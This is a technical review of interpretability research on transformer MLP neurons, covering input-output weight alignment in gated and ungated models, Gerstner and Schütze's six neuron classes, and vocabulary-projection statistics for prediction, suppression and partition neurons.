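An opposed neuron need not be active on most tokens, so the finding does not hold in reverse. In the 405-million-parameter models of Oh and colleagues, about five in six neurons are opposed. Of the 16 neurons in each layer that contribute most to the trace, whether positively or negatively, 98.5% are opposed. Opposition is strongest in the middle of the network, and opposed neurons in the early layers have small norm products. An explanation of the frequently active early neurons in GPT-2 may therefore not apply to opposed neurons in general.

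Gerstner and Schütze report a similar relation in OLMo-7B, a gated model, where a neuron's input-output cosine has a strong negative correlation with the share of tokens on which its gate product is positive. *GLUScope* presents this as an example use of its activation dataset and gives neither a coefficient nor a comparison of layers. The sample code uses only neurons from layer 15, so a difference between early and late layers could not produce the correlation there.

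Gate frequency differs slightly from activation frequency, and the dip in Swish complicates the comparison. Suppose a neuron's gate product is −1 on 95% of tokens and 3 on the rest, so Swish averages about −0.11. If the neuron has a positive cosine, it strengthens what it reads on the few tokens where the gate opens, but has a slight weakening effect on average. A neuron with a negative cosine and a gate that is usually open also weakens what it reads. The correlation could thus mean that both kinds weaken what they read on most tokens, though the effect is much smaller in neurons whose gates rarely open.

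### Removing a constant component

The residual stream has a large component along its mean direction on almost every token. A neuron whose input weight points in that direction would activate on almost every token, and an output weight pointing the opposite way would shrink that component. This would explain why the neurons that activate often are the ones whose output weights oppose their input weights.

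However, the mean direction alone can produce a cosine of −0.8 only if the input and output weights each have a cosine of at least 0.8 in absolute value with it. In Tuomi's measurements of Phi-2, the median absolute cosine for input weights was 0.07–0.12. These medians cover all neurons, mostly in deeper layers, so they don't rule out a small group of early neurons with much stronger alignment.

If this explanation is correct, subtracting the mean direction from both weight vectors should bring their cosine close to zero. The activations should vary little compared with their average, so replacing them with that average should do little harm. The neurons should also resemble one another. For example, two output weight vectors that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.64 with each other.

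The gated result is harder to explain in this way. In an ungated neuron, w_in affects both how often the neuron activates and the cosine between w_in and w_out, but in a gated neuron, w_gate sets how often the gate opens and isn't part of that cosine. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and input weights of most neurons are close to perpendicular. A gate that responds to the mean direction could therefore be open on most tokens while the neuron reads and writes other directions, and this explanation gives no reason for that neuron's cosine to be negative.

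### Clearing used information

Early layers may use parts of the current token's embedding that later layers do not need. Neurons that erased those parts on every token would have to be active almost everywhere. If neurons do this, their activations should vary with the text, and replacing the activations with their average should restore the erased information. A simple classifier trained to detect that information in the residual stream should do worse after the layer than before it, and should improve when the neurons are switched off.

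This explanation would also account for the lack of universal neurons. A neuron that is always well above its threshold is nearly linear, and a group of linear neurons can divide up the same erasure in many ways. In two dimensions, a pair of neurons that read (1, 0) and (0, 1) and write the negatives of those directions has exactly the same combined effect as a pair that does this along the two diagonals. Separately trained copies of a model could therefore erase the same vectors without having any matching neurons. Aligning the copies' residual streams and comparing the combined effect of their frequent neurons would test this.

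Always-active neurons would fit the general "memory management" that Elhage and colleagues proposed. They also suggested that opposed neurons might delete information only in some contexts. OPT models may contain examples, since Voita and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of these models that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. As Gerstner and Schütze note, that finding did not come from the weights, so these neurons may or may not have negative cosines.

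Oh and colleagues also found that most neurons in their 405-million-parameter models have little direct effect on the token scores, and act through the neurons in later layers that read their output. This is compatible with deletion but doesn't establish it. We would not expect later neurons to respond to a deletion if nothing downstream used the cleared direction, but they would respond if the model had reused the freed space, because a failure to clear it would corrupt the new contents.

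### A general tendency to push back

Opposed weights may also damp whatever arrives at the layer, with each neuron contributing a little, rather than act on particular pieces of information. The best evidence for this comes from Oh and colleagues, who split the Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, which are negative along directions where the layer shrinks differences. From the fifth to the twenty-first layer of their 405-million-parameter models, negative eigenvalues made up more than nine-tenths of the sum of squared eigenvalues, compared with half for randomly re-paired weights.

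In the middle of the network, only about a third of the layer's symmetry came from neurons whose output weights oppose or reinforce their own input weights. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes. A neuron with an unremarkable cosine can therefore help erase a direction, and a survey of individual cosines will miss its contribution.

Damping predicts that most neurons have opposed input and output weights, but it doesn't by itself predict that the neurons active most often are the most opposed. One possible explanation is that an output weight receives a useful gradient mainly on tokens where its neuron is active, so a steady training pressure toward opposition would act most often on those neurons. Nobody seems to have tested this.

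Training experiments by Oh and colleagues narrow the possible explanations somewhat. When they moved output weights to different neurons partway through training, the output weights adapted to their new input weights, while the input weights changed little. The negative sign appeared within the first few percent of training, before the pairing was strong. It did not appear in models trained on the same tokens in shuffled order.

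The last result is hard to reconcile with two of the explanations. Shuffled text still has common and rare tokens, so the stream presumably still has a mean direction to remove. The optimiser is also the same, so damping cannot be just a side effect of how it updates the weights. The explanation that neurons clear used information fits the result better, because shuffled text gives a model little context to compute with and so little to clear afterwards. However, these experiments concern neurons in general, and nobody has repeated them for the frequent early neurons in GPT-2.

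Reversing the output weights of opposed neurons pushed the model's predictions towards common tokens. This could mean that the neurons normally suppress a component shared by all tokens, which would favour constant removal as the explanation. The reversal could also have damaged the model's ability to use context, leaving it to predict mostly from token frequency.

### The limit near ±0.8

Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that hardly any cosines lie outside the range from about −0.8 to 0.8. Chance cannot explain this limit, because 0.8 is about 22 standard deviations from zero for random vectors in GPT2-small. In the gated models of Gerstner and Schütze, the cosines of the main cluster of neurons also stay well short of 1.

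A neuron whose input and output weights have a cosine of −0.8 can do much more than erase the direction it reads. For every 0.8 units it writes against its input weight, it writes 0.6 units at right angles to it. Gerstner and Schütze take this to mean that neurons add new but related information, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

The remainder could also be noise from training. If 80% of each vector's squared length lies along a common direction and the other 20% is random, the cosine has an absolute value of about 0.8. If noise is the cause, the limit should change with the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training.

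Superposition could also keep the cosine above −1, even for a neuron that erases a feature perfectly. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). To detect the first without responding to the second, a neuron must read along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the second feature. To erase the first feature, it must write along (−1, 0). The cosine between these read and write directions is −0.8, even though the neuron writes only the negative of the feature it detects. Because the cosine depends on how much the features overlap, superposition would explain why cosines stay below 1 in absolute value but not why so many neurons would share the same limit.

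## Alignment between input and output weights in gated neurons

An ungated neuron reads one direction, so a single cosine describes how its output weights align with its input weights. A gated neuron reads two directions, and its output weights may align with both, one or neither. Gerstner and Schütze sorted these possibilities into six classes and classified every MLP neuron in 12 models. In the early-middle layers of all 12, neurons whose output weights point along their input weights are far more common than those whose output weights point against them. The ungated models discussed above mostly show the opposite.

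### Three cosines and their signs

The three weight vectors form three pairs, so a gated neuron has three cosines: cos(w_in, w_out), cos(w_gate, w_out) and cos(w_gate, w_in). These determine the directions of the vectors relative to one another, so if two neurons have the same three cosines, a rotation or reflection maps the directions of one onto those of the other.

Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out does not change what the neuron computes, but it flips the signs of cos(w_gate, w_in) and cos(w_gate, w_out), so neither sign is meaningful alone. The product of these two cosines keeps its sign. For example, a neuron with cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 is equivalent to one with −0.6 and 0.6, and the product is −0.36 in both. Gerstner and Schütze define their classes by the signed value of cos(w_in, w_out) and the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out). They use cos(w_gate, w_in) only as a secondary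 check.

The three cosines also limit one another. If w_gate and w_in are perpendicular, the two cosines with w_out are the coordinates of a unit vector along two perpendicular axes, so

cos(w_gate, w_out)² + cos(w_in, w_out)² ≤ 1

The two sides are equal when w_out lies in the plane of the two reading vectors. If the reading vectors are perpendicular, w_out can therefore have a cosine of about 0.71 with both, but not 0.8. If they are parallel, their cosines with w_out must have the same absolute value.

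### Six classes

Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero when its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to an angle below 60° or above 120°. In the following example, R is the direction for predicting "review" as the next token, V is the direction for expecting a verb, and T is a third direction. All three are perpendicular to each other.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | w_gate, w_in, w_out in the example |
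|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | R, R, R |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | at most 0.5 | V, R, R |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | R, R, −R |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | at most 0.5 | V, R, −R |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | R, V, R |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | at most 0.5 | V, R, T |

If all the weight vectors have length 1 and the nonlinearity is Swish, the neurons write the following amounts along R (along T in the last row) for three inputs.

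| Class | "review" predicted (R = 2), verb expected (V = 1) | "review" disfavoured (R = −2), verb expected (V = 1) | "review" predicted (R = 2), verb not expected (V = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 3.52 | 0.48 | 3.52 |
| Conditional enrichment | 1.46 | −1.46 | −0.54 |
| Depletion | −3.52 | −0.48 | −3.52 |
| Conditional depletion | −1.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Proportional change | 1.76 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
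| Orthogonal output | 1.46 | −1.46 | −0.54 |

When a verb is expected, the conditional enrichment neuron pushes R further from zero, whether R is positive or negative. The plain enrichment neuron strengthens only a positive R, because a negative R closes its gate. The proportional change neuron acts only when "review" is already present, and the expectation of a verb determines whether it adds or subtracts "review".

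In the last column, the gates of the two conditional neurons are slightly closed. Swish dips below zero there, which reverses the neurons' effects. The class names describe their effects when the gates are open.

### Four neurons from OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate each of the six classes with one neuron from the last few layers of OLMo-7B. The enrichment example is the "review" neuron described at the start, and the depletion example is the "again" neuron.

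Neuron 9766 of layer 28 is a conditional enrichment neuron for "well". Both of its reading vectors respond when the residual stream already favours "well", and the neuron then promotes that token further. Its strongest activation was on "Oh", just before ", well".

Neuron 10900 of layer 29 is classed as conditional depletion, but its most typical effect is to promote a token. Its gate product is positive when the residual stream points towards "today" or "nowadays" and away from "these", and its input product is positive when the stream points away from "these". The neuron then adds the direction for "these", presumably because "these days" would fit where "nowadays" does. This depletes the "not these" direction, so "depletion" here need not mean lowering a token's score.

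Neuron 10972 of layer 30 is the example of proportional change. It promotes "when" if "when" is absent from the stream and words about time are present. If words about time are absent too, it suppresses "when" further. Neuron 4180 of layer 29 is the example of orthogonal output. It reads directions related to "here" and "therein" and writes "there", as in "here or there".

All four come from the same selection as the "review" neuron, so they are easier to interpret than most.

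### Atypical variants

In the example with R, V and T, each class has the expected cosine between w_gate and w_in, but real neurons can differ. Suppose w_gate and w_in are perpendicular and w_out lies halfway between them. Both cosines with w_out are then 0.71, which makes the neuron an enrichment neuron even though the cosine between w_gate and w_in is 0. Gerstner and Schütze call such a neuron atypical.

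Conditional enrichment has an atypical variant of the reverse kind. If w_in is at 45° to both w_gate and w_out, w_out can be partly aligned with w_in and perpendicular to w_gate, even though the two reading vectors have a cosine of 0.71. Depletion, conditional depletion and proportional change also have atypical variants. Orthogonal output has none, because the reading vectors can be at any angle to each other when the output weight is perpendicular to both.

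### The survey of 12 models

The 12 models have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Gerstner and Schütze present Llama-3.2-3B as representative. About 25% of its neurons write along or against a direction they read, so they belong to one of the five classes other than orthogonal output. The share is as high as 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few in the late layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

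In Llama-3.2-3B, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) peaks in the early-middle layers and later falls below zero, so most neurons near the end have input and output weights that are at least slightly opposed. The other models follow a similar pattern, but some have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers, and the first layer varies widely between models.

OLMo-7B has a larger share of neurons outside the orthogonal output class than Llama-3.2-3B, about 45%:

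| Class | Typical | Atypical | Share of all 352,256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 24 | 236 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 674 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | 243 | 604 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,439 | 44 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | 23,814 | 128 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | – | 54.6% |

Despite the names, atypical neurons outnumber typical ones by about ten to one in the enrichment class and by more than two to one in the depletion class. A neuron in either class is typical only if its gate, input and output weight vectors all lie near one line, and few neurons in any model have gate and input weights that similar.

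The categories are also less sharply divided than their names suggest. Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its two cosines with w_out and found no cluster around zero, as there would be if orthogonal output neurons wrote in directions unrelated to what they read. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to the same large cluster as the conditional enrichment neurons, but fall on the side of the 0.5 cutoff closer to zero.

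### How the counts depend on the threshold

Gerstner and Schütze call the 0.5 cut-off relatively permissive, which it is compared with the ideal value of 1 but not with chance. In OLMo-7B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from the zero expected by chance. The "there" neuron's gate and output weights have a cosine of −0.41, which is 26 standard deviations from zero, yet the neuron counts as an example of orthogonal output.

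The six example neurons show how easily a class can change:

| Neuron | cos(w_gate, w_in) | cos(w_gate, w_out) | cos(w_in, w_out) | Class at 0.4 | Class at 0.5 | Class at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | 0.529 | 0.505 | 0.706 | enrichment | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| "well" | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.598 | enrichment | conditional enrichment | orthogonal output |
| "again" | −0.716 | 0.722 | −0.854 | depletion | depletion | depletion |
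| "these" | 0.499 | −0.499 | −0.578 | depletion | conditional depletion | orthogonal output |
| "when" | −0.454 | 0.581 | −0.418 | depletion | proportional change | orthogonal output |
| "there" | −0.027 | −0.406 | 0.067 | proportional change | orthogonal output | orthogonal output |

Only the "again" neuron stays in the same class at all three thresholds. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.498 would reclassify the "these" neuron as a plain depletion neuron.

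Counts for a whole layer can change just as much with the threshold, because many neurons have cosines close to it. As an invented example, suppose the values of cos(w_in, w_out) in a layer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then 63% of the neurons would be above a threshold of 0.4, 37% above 0.5 and 16% above 0.6. A statement such as "half the neurons in these layers" therefore needs to include the threshold used.

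*Closed Gates Leak* sorts neurons by sign alone, which amounts to a threshold of zero. In the middle layers of ten gated models, it counts between 53% and 91% of neurons as strengthening. At a threshold of 0.5, 35% of all OLMo-7B neurons write along w_in, 4% write against it, and 61% count as neither. These figures cover different models and layers, so they aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap must come from weakly aligned neurons that the stricter threshold leaves out.

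The median of cos(w_in, w_out) changes from positive to negative with depth. This is the survey's most secure finding because computing the median requires no threshold. The class counts depend on the threshold chosen, so they are better treated as descriptions of the neurons at that threshold.

### Double checking

Most neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and input weights. Gerstner and Schütze propose that this lets a neuron check for one concept in two ways, which they call double checking. Two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If the third vector stands for a concept, a neuron whose gate and input weights are the other two can respond to the concept through both.

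They explain that double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both reading vectors are (1, 0), the gate is open and the activation is positive wherever the first coordinate is positive, which is half of all directions. If w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1), this happens only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of all directions.

A little algebra shows what the neuron does elsewhere. Let w_gate and w_in have length 1 and cosine c, let p be the unit vector along their sum, and let q be the unit vector along their difference. When the gate is well open, Swish changes its input very little, so the activation is approximately

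(w_gate · x)(w_in · x) = ½(1 + c)(p · x)² − ½(1 − c)(q · x)²

The shared direction p raises the activation, and q, the direction in which the two reading vectors differ, lowers it. The second term vanishes when the reading vectors are identical (c = 1) and has the same weight as the first when they are perpendicular (c = 0).

The following table gives the activation for inputs of equal length as they turn away from p towards the gate weight, as a fraction of the activation at p itself:

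| Angle from p | Identical reading vectors | Perpendicular reading vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The neuron with perpendicular reading vectors has the sharper response, but it can still have an effect when the two checks disagree. If the gate product is positive and the input product is negative, it subtracts w_out, so a double-checking neuron for "review" would suppress "review". If the input product is positive and the gate product is negative, the neuron outputs almost nothing. The input weight thus determines the direction of the effect, and the gate weight determines its strength.

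*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) derives a related result from the gradient of the activation, the direction in which a small change to the stream alters the activation most. When the gate is open and the two products have similar sizes, the gradient lies along w_gate + w_in for positive activations and along w_in − w_gate for strongly negative ones. A double-checking neuron may therefore also detect a second pattern, for which its activation has the opposite sign.

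Nearly perpendicular reading vectors are weak evidence that neurons actually use double checking, because chance alone would also produce them. The evidence has to come from a concept that both vectors share. Gerstner and Schütze point to the "well", "these" and "there" neurons, but the reading vectors of the first two are only about 60° apart and count as roughly perpendicular only because their cosines fall just below 0.5. For the "well" neuron, disagreement between the checks lowers the activation about a third as strongly as agreement raises it. In the "there" neuron, the angle is close to 90°.

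A neuron in layer 24 of OLMo-7B gives better support for double checking. Gerstner and Schütze compared each of its three weight vectors with the token vectors and found that the four best matches for each were related to the Philippines, although the gate weight was not very similar to the other two. Weight vectors can share tokens in this way even when cos(w_gate, w_in) is low. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with a token's vector and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is only 0.09. A survey of shared tokens in all neurons, compared with mismatched pairs of gate and input weights, would show whether double checking is common or limited to neurons that are easy to interpret.

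### Opposite weights, similar average effects

The most strongly opposed neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the first quarter of the network, whereas opposition in gated models appears mainly towards the end. Gerstner and Schütze conclude from this contrast that findings about GPT-2 and other ungated models may not carry over to gated ones.

In the ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained, the share of aligned neurons rises with depth, whereas in gated models the alignment peaks early and then declines. In the ungated models with four to twelve layers, almost all neurons in the early layers have opposed weights, and the opposition grows stronger until just before the middle. Aligned neurons first appear around the middle, and their share in the second half rises to between a quarter and a half. Only the first layer of the twelve-layer models departs from this pattern.

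The layers differ much more clearly in their weights than in what they do on average. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a given token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes negative gate products as uncommon in most neurons, which may be consistent with this if it refers to tokens on which a neuron is strongly active. A strengthening neuron with a closed gate subtracts a small multiple of the direction it reads, as in the last column of the table for R and V. Each effect is slight, but thousands of neurons contribute at once.

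To measure the total effect, *Closed Gates Leak* nudged the residual stream in random directions and recorded how the MLP's output changed. On average, the MLPs in the ten gated models cancelled 15% to 46% of the nudge. The effect varied widely by direction, and the MLPs amplified the nudge in between a fifth and a third of directions. In seven of the ten models, closed gates accounted for essentially all of the average effect. In Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini and OLMo-1B, they accounted for 90%, 77% and 66%, and most of the rest came from weakening neurons whose gates were open.

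Ungated models can also damp what their layers read, but they do so through active neurons with opposed weights. The two designs may contrast because both benefit from damping but achieve it differently. An ungated neuron generally needs a negative cosine to damp its input, whereas a gated neuron whose gate is usually closed needs a positive one. During training, OLMo-1B seems to have shifted from damping mostly through open neurons with opposed weights to damping mostly through closed neurons with aligned weights.

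Oh and colleagues found the same reversal in OLMo-1B using a different approach. In the first layers, the weights alone suggest that neurons amplify what they read, but they oppose it when the measure is averaged over tokens. In the last layer, the 16 strongest neurons mostly amplify what they read by the token-averaged measure, whereas the survey's median cosine is negative. The sign of the weights in this model therefore seems to be the opposite of the average effect in both the first layers and the last, although the last-layer result compares a few strong neurons with the median of all neurons.

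None of this proves that the gate is the cause, because the surveyed gated models also differ from GPT-2 in size, training data and, in most cases, the type of normalisation. Damping isn't universal either, since *Closed Gates Leak* found that the MLPs of the ungated OPT-1.3B and the gated gpt-oss-20b do not damp what the previous layer wrote. Averaging over all tokens can also hide what happens on the few tokens where a neuron's gate is wide open. On those tokens, a conditional enrichment neuron has its largest effect and strengthens what it reads.

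### Enriching early and sharpening late

Gerstner and Schütze offer their own explanation for the order of the layers, building on a 2024 proposal by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark that language models process text in stages. In the feature engineering stage, early layers build up a richer description of the input. In the residual sharpening stage, the last layers remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. Conditional enrichment neurons would carry out feature engineering, and depletion neurons would carry out residual sharpening.

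The first half of the hypothesis also draws on research into how models recall facts. Geva and colleagues argued in 2023 that early layers add related attributes to the representation of a subject, so that later layers can pick out the relevant one. A neuron whose output weight is similar but not identical to its input weight could add such attributes.

Layer 4 of OLMo-7B contains several conditional enrichment neurons that fit this description. One activates on "Thailand", and its output weight matches "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". Another activates on "Massachusetts", and its weight vectors match "Massachusetts" and "Boston". Similar neurons activate on "Italy", "Egypt", "Vietnam" and "Xbox". Gerstner and Schütze noticed some of these neurons because they activated on a name, and they describe most of the analysis as quick and dirty. They don't report how many of the other conditional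 enrichment neurons write related concepts.

The same class also has different functions at different depths. In the late layers, the enrichment and conditional enrichment neurons examined wrote the same concept they read, as with "review" and "well", which reinforces a prediction without adding anything new. A cosine of 0.6 is compatible with both reinforcing a prediction and adding new information, so the class alone can't identify the stage.

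Closed gates also pose a problem for the enrichment hypothesis in early layers. If a layer full of conditional enrichment neurons damps the average direction, its overall effect isn't enrichment. A narrower hypothesis could still hold, in which the layer is selective because a few neurons with open gates add related concepts while the many with closed gates slightly weaken everything else. But the weights can't provide evidence for this, because it depends on which gates open together.

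Depletion is harder to assess because there are few depletion neurons and their functions vary. The "again" neuron, for instance, sometimes strengthens "again". OLMo-7B's only two entropy neurons, as Gerstner and Schütze define them, are conditional depletion neurons in the last layer. When their gates are open, they would shrink the part of the stream that the unembedding discards, which would raise the model's confidence without removing unwanted attributes.

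The direct test is to switch off each class in turn and see whether factual recall suffers in one case and the precision of predictions in the other. Gerstner and Schütze planned such ablations, but their May 2025 text, the source of the six classes and all their counts, contains none. They have since revised the work considerably. Their paper *GLUScope* cites it under a new title, *Weakening neurons*, and refers to a section on weight preprocessing that the 2025 text lacks. OLMo-7B has no normalisation gain to fold into its weights, so its counts should be largely unaffected, but cosines for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models may have changed.

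Oh and colleagues cite a 2026 version of *Weakening neurons* with two additional authors, Hilal AlQuabeh and Kentaro Inui. They report that it sorts neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compares them with mismatched pairs, which are a better-founded standard than a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The phrase "outsize influence" in its subtitle refers to the weakening neurons. If they do have such influence, the 4% of OLMo-7B's neurons in the two depletion classes may matter far out of proportion to their number.

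## Output weights compared with the vocabulary

The input-output cosine shows whether a neuron writes the same direction it reads, but not what that direction means. Comparing the output weight w_out with the unembedding matrix W_U can relate the direction to specific tokens, because the product W_U w_out estimates the neuron's direct effect on each token's score.

### From output weight to token scores

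The idea grew out of the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding, as if that layer were the last. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied the same step to single neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). Dar and colleagues interpreted other parameters, including those of attention heads, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022).

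Geva and colleagues split a neuron's effect on a token into two factors. The static score is the dot product of w_out with the token's vector, and it is the same in every text. The dynamic coefficient is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text but is the same for every token. Before the softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, the neuron multiplies each token's probability by

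exp(activation × static score)

With a static score of 5 and an activation of 0.5, the factor is about 12. A token's probability then rises from 1% to about 11%, if the neuron doesn't change the other tokens' logits. As long as the activation is positive, the weights alone determine which tokens gain most.

### Themes among the top tokens

Ranking 50,000 tokens always puts some at the top, even if they are unrelated, so Geva and colleagues checked whether the top tokens had something in common. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing read the 30 tokens that scored highest for each neuron's output weights and noted any pattern that at least four of them shared. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi" among its top tokens, and another had "which", "whose"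 and "whom".

| Vector projected onto the vocabulary | Top tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight of one neuron | 37% | 55% |
| Random vector | 16% | 23% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer, ignoring stop words and punctuation | 12% | 20% |

The random vectors are an important control because people find patterns in almost any list. Trained token vectors also cluster by meaning, so even a random direction near one food word will lie near others. The contrast in GPT-2 was sharper for patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar, at 25% of top tokens against 4%. The low figures for whole layers suggest that summing thousands of neurons' outputs obscures what each contributes.

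Still, the annotators found no pattern for nearly two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns, since many tokens are word fragments and some patterns require specialist knowledge to recognize. Each vector took 8.5 minutes to annotate, so this method is impractical for a whole model.

### Variance, skew and kurtosis

Gurnee and colleagues replaced reading with statistics. Let s be a token's score, μ the mean over the vocabulary and σ the standard deviation. Three averages over all tokens describe the shape of the distribution:

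variance = average of (s − μ)²

skew = average of ((s − μ)/σ)³

excess kurtosis = average of ((s − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Variance measures how much the neuron changes the scores relative to one another. Skew is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large when a few tokens' scores lie very far from the rest. Subtracting 3 from kurtosis gives a normal distribution a value of zero, though some papers omit this step.

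The following table applies these measures to four invented neurons in a vocabulary of 20 tokens, two of which are years:

| Neuron | Token scores | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 5 for the two years, 0 for the rest | 2.25 | 2.67 | 5.11 |
| Suppression | −5 for the two years, 0 for the rest | 2.25 | −2.67 | 5.11 |
| Partition | 2 for ten tokens, −2 for the other ten | 4.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
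| Unremarkable | −2 once, −1 five times, 0 eight times, 1 five times, 2 once | 0.90 | 0 | −0.41 |

Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis and differ in the sign of their skew. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, so their variance distinguishes them. An entropy neuron would have a variance near zero.

Kurtosis mainly measures how few tokens a neuron affects. If a neuron raises a share p of the vocabulary by equal amounts and leaves the rest unchanged, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, however large the increase. If verbs made up a tenth of the vocabulary, a neuron that raised all verbs equally and nothing else would have an excess kurtosis of only about 5. A neuron's output can therefore be meaningful even if its kurtosis is low.

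Doubling w_out quadruples the variance but doesn't affect skew or kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues compute all three from cosines, which removes the effect of the lengths of both w_out and the token vectors. The token vectors' lengths matter because some tokens rarely occur in training and end up with vectors of extreme length. Avrahamy and colleagues used raw scores to search for directions of high kurtosis, and their search kept settling on these "glitch tokens" until they excluded them.

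None of the three measures depends on which tokens have the extreme scores. Shuffling the scores among the tokens would turn a neuron for years into a neuron for an arbitrary handful of words, with the same variance, skew and kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran several hundred automated tests with labels such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals". Each test splits the vocabulary by a label and computes the share of the variance that the label explains:

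1 − (average variance within the two groups, weighted by size) / (total variance)

For the prediction neuron in the table, the label "is a year" explains all the variance, since the scores don't vary within either group.

### Prediction first, suppression last

In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron that raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, which makes the model more likely to predict the start of a new word. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these three kinds.

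Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. This pattern hardly varied among the five separately trained copies of GPT2-medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which might have produced the pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

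The late suppression neurons qualify an earlier conclusion by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the researchers examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. These neurons gave the model's eventual choice an average score of 1.3 when it rose to the top, and gave a leading candidate an average of 0.1 when it fell behind. Other tokens therefore seem to have overtaken the candidate without these neurons suppressing it.

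Averages like these can conceal strong suppression. Even as the model's eventual choice rose to the top, the lowest scores it received from individual neurons were around −4.9. Geva and colleagues also counted such rises only in layers before the last, so they would have missed much of what suppression neurons do in the last layer. The two sets of results are compatible if the model mostly promotes candidates in earlier layers and corrects them in the final ones.

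### Suppressing the token that comes next

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token comes from the set they suppress. This is surprising, because one would expect a neuron that suppresses years, for example, to activate when a year is out of place.

This makes sense if suppression neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain. Suppose years make up 1% of next tokens overall, but 30% of next tokens when a suppression neuron is active. A year is then 30 times as likely as usual when the neuron is active, even though the neuron lowers the score for years. The neuron could be improving the prediction by lowering the model's estimate from 50% to 30%.

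The model also has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues propose an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron makes a rough estimate of whether a year comes next and the errors partly cancel when the model adds the outputs. Averaging would explain why there are several neurons for years, but not why some have the opposite sign. That is probably because a GELU neuron can add large amounts of w_out but can subtract only very small ones. The model needs neurons of both kinds to correct an estimate in both directions.

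The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, since it shows only when the neurons activate and how many share a set of tokens. A stronger test would remove all but one of the year neurons and check whether the model assigns less accurate probabilities to years.

### The same roles in OLMo-7B

Gurnee and colleagues describe the roles without setting cut-offs, so Gerstner and Schütze had to choose their own when they looked for these neurons in OLMo-7B. They labelled the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, which put the cut-off at 0.0007, about three times the variance that random directions would give in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. For prediction and suppression neurons, they used kurtosis alone because it was strongly correlated with the size of the skew. They set the cut-off at an excess kurtosis of about 231, high enough to exclude every partition neuron.

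| Role | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,319 |
| Suppression | 410 |
| Partition | 1,000 |
| Entropy | 2 |
| Attention deactivation (neurons with no other role) | 4 |
| No role | 349,521 |

Less than 1% of the 352,256 neurons have a role, but this share depends heavily on the thresholds. The kurtosis threshold of 231 is very high. If each of the 351 numbers from 1700 to 2050 were a single token in a vocabulary of 50,257, a neuron that raised all of them equally and did nothing else would score only 138. Gurnee and colleagues used a cutoff of 10 when they plotted the skew of high-kurtosis neurons in GPT2-medium. The count of 1,319 therefore covers only neurons with a very narrow output. The number of partition neurons also depends on a choice, because it was fixed in advance.

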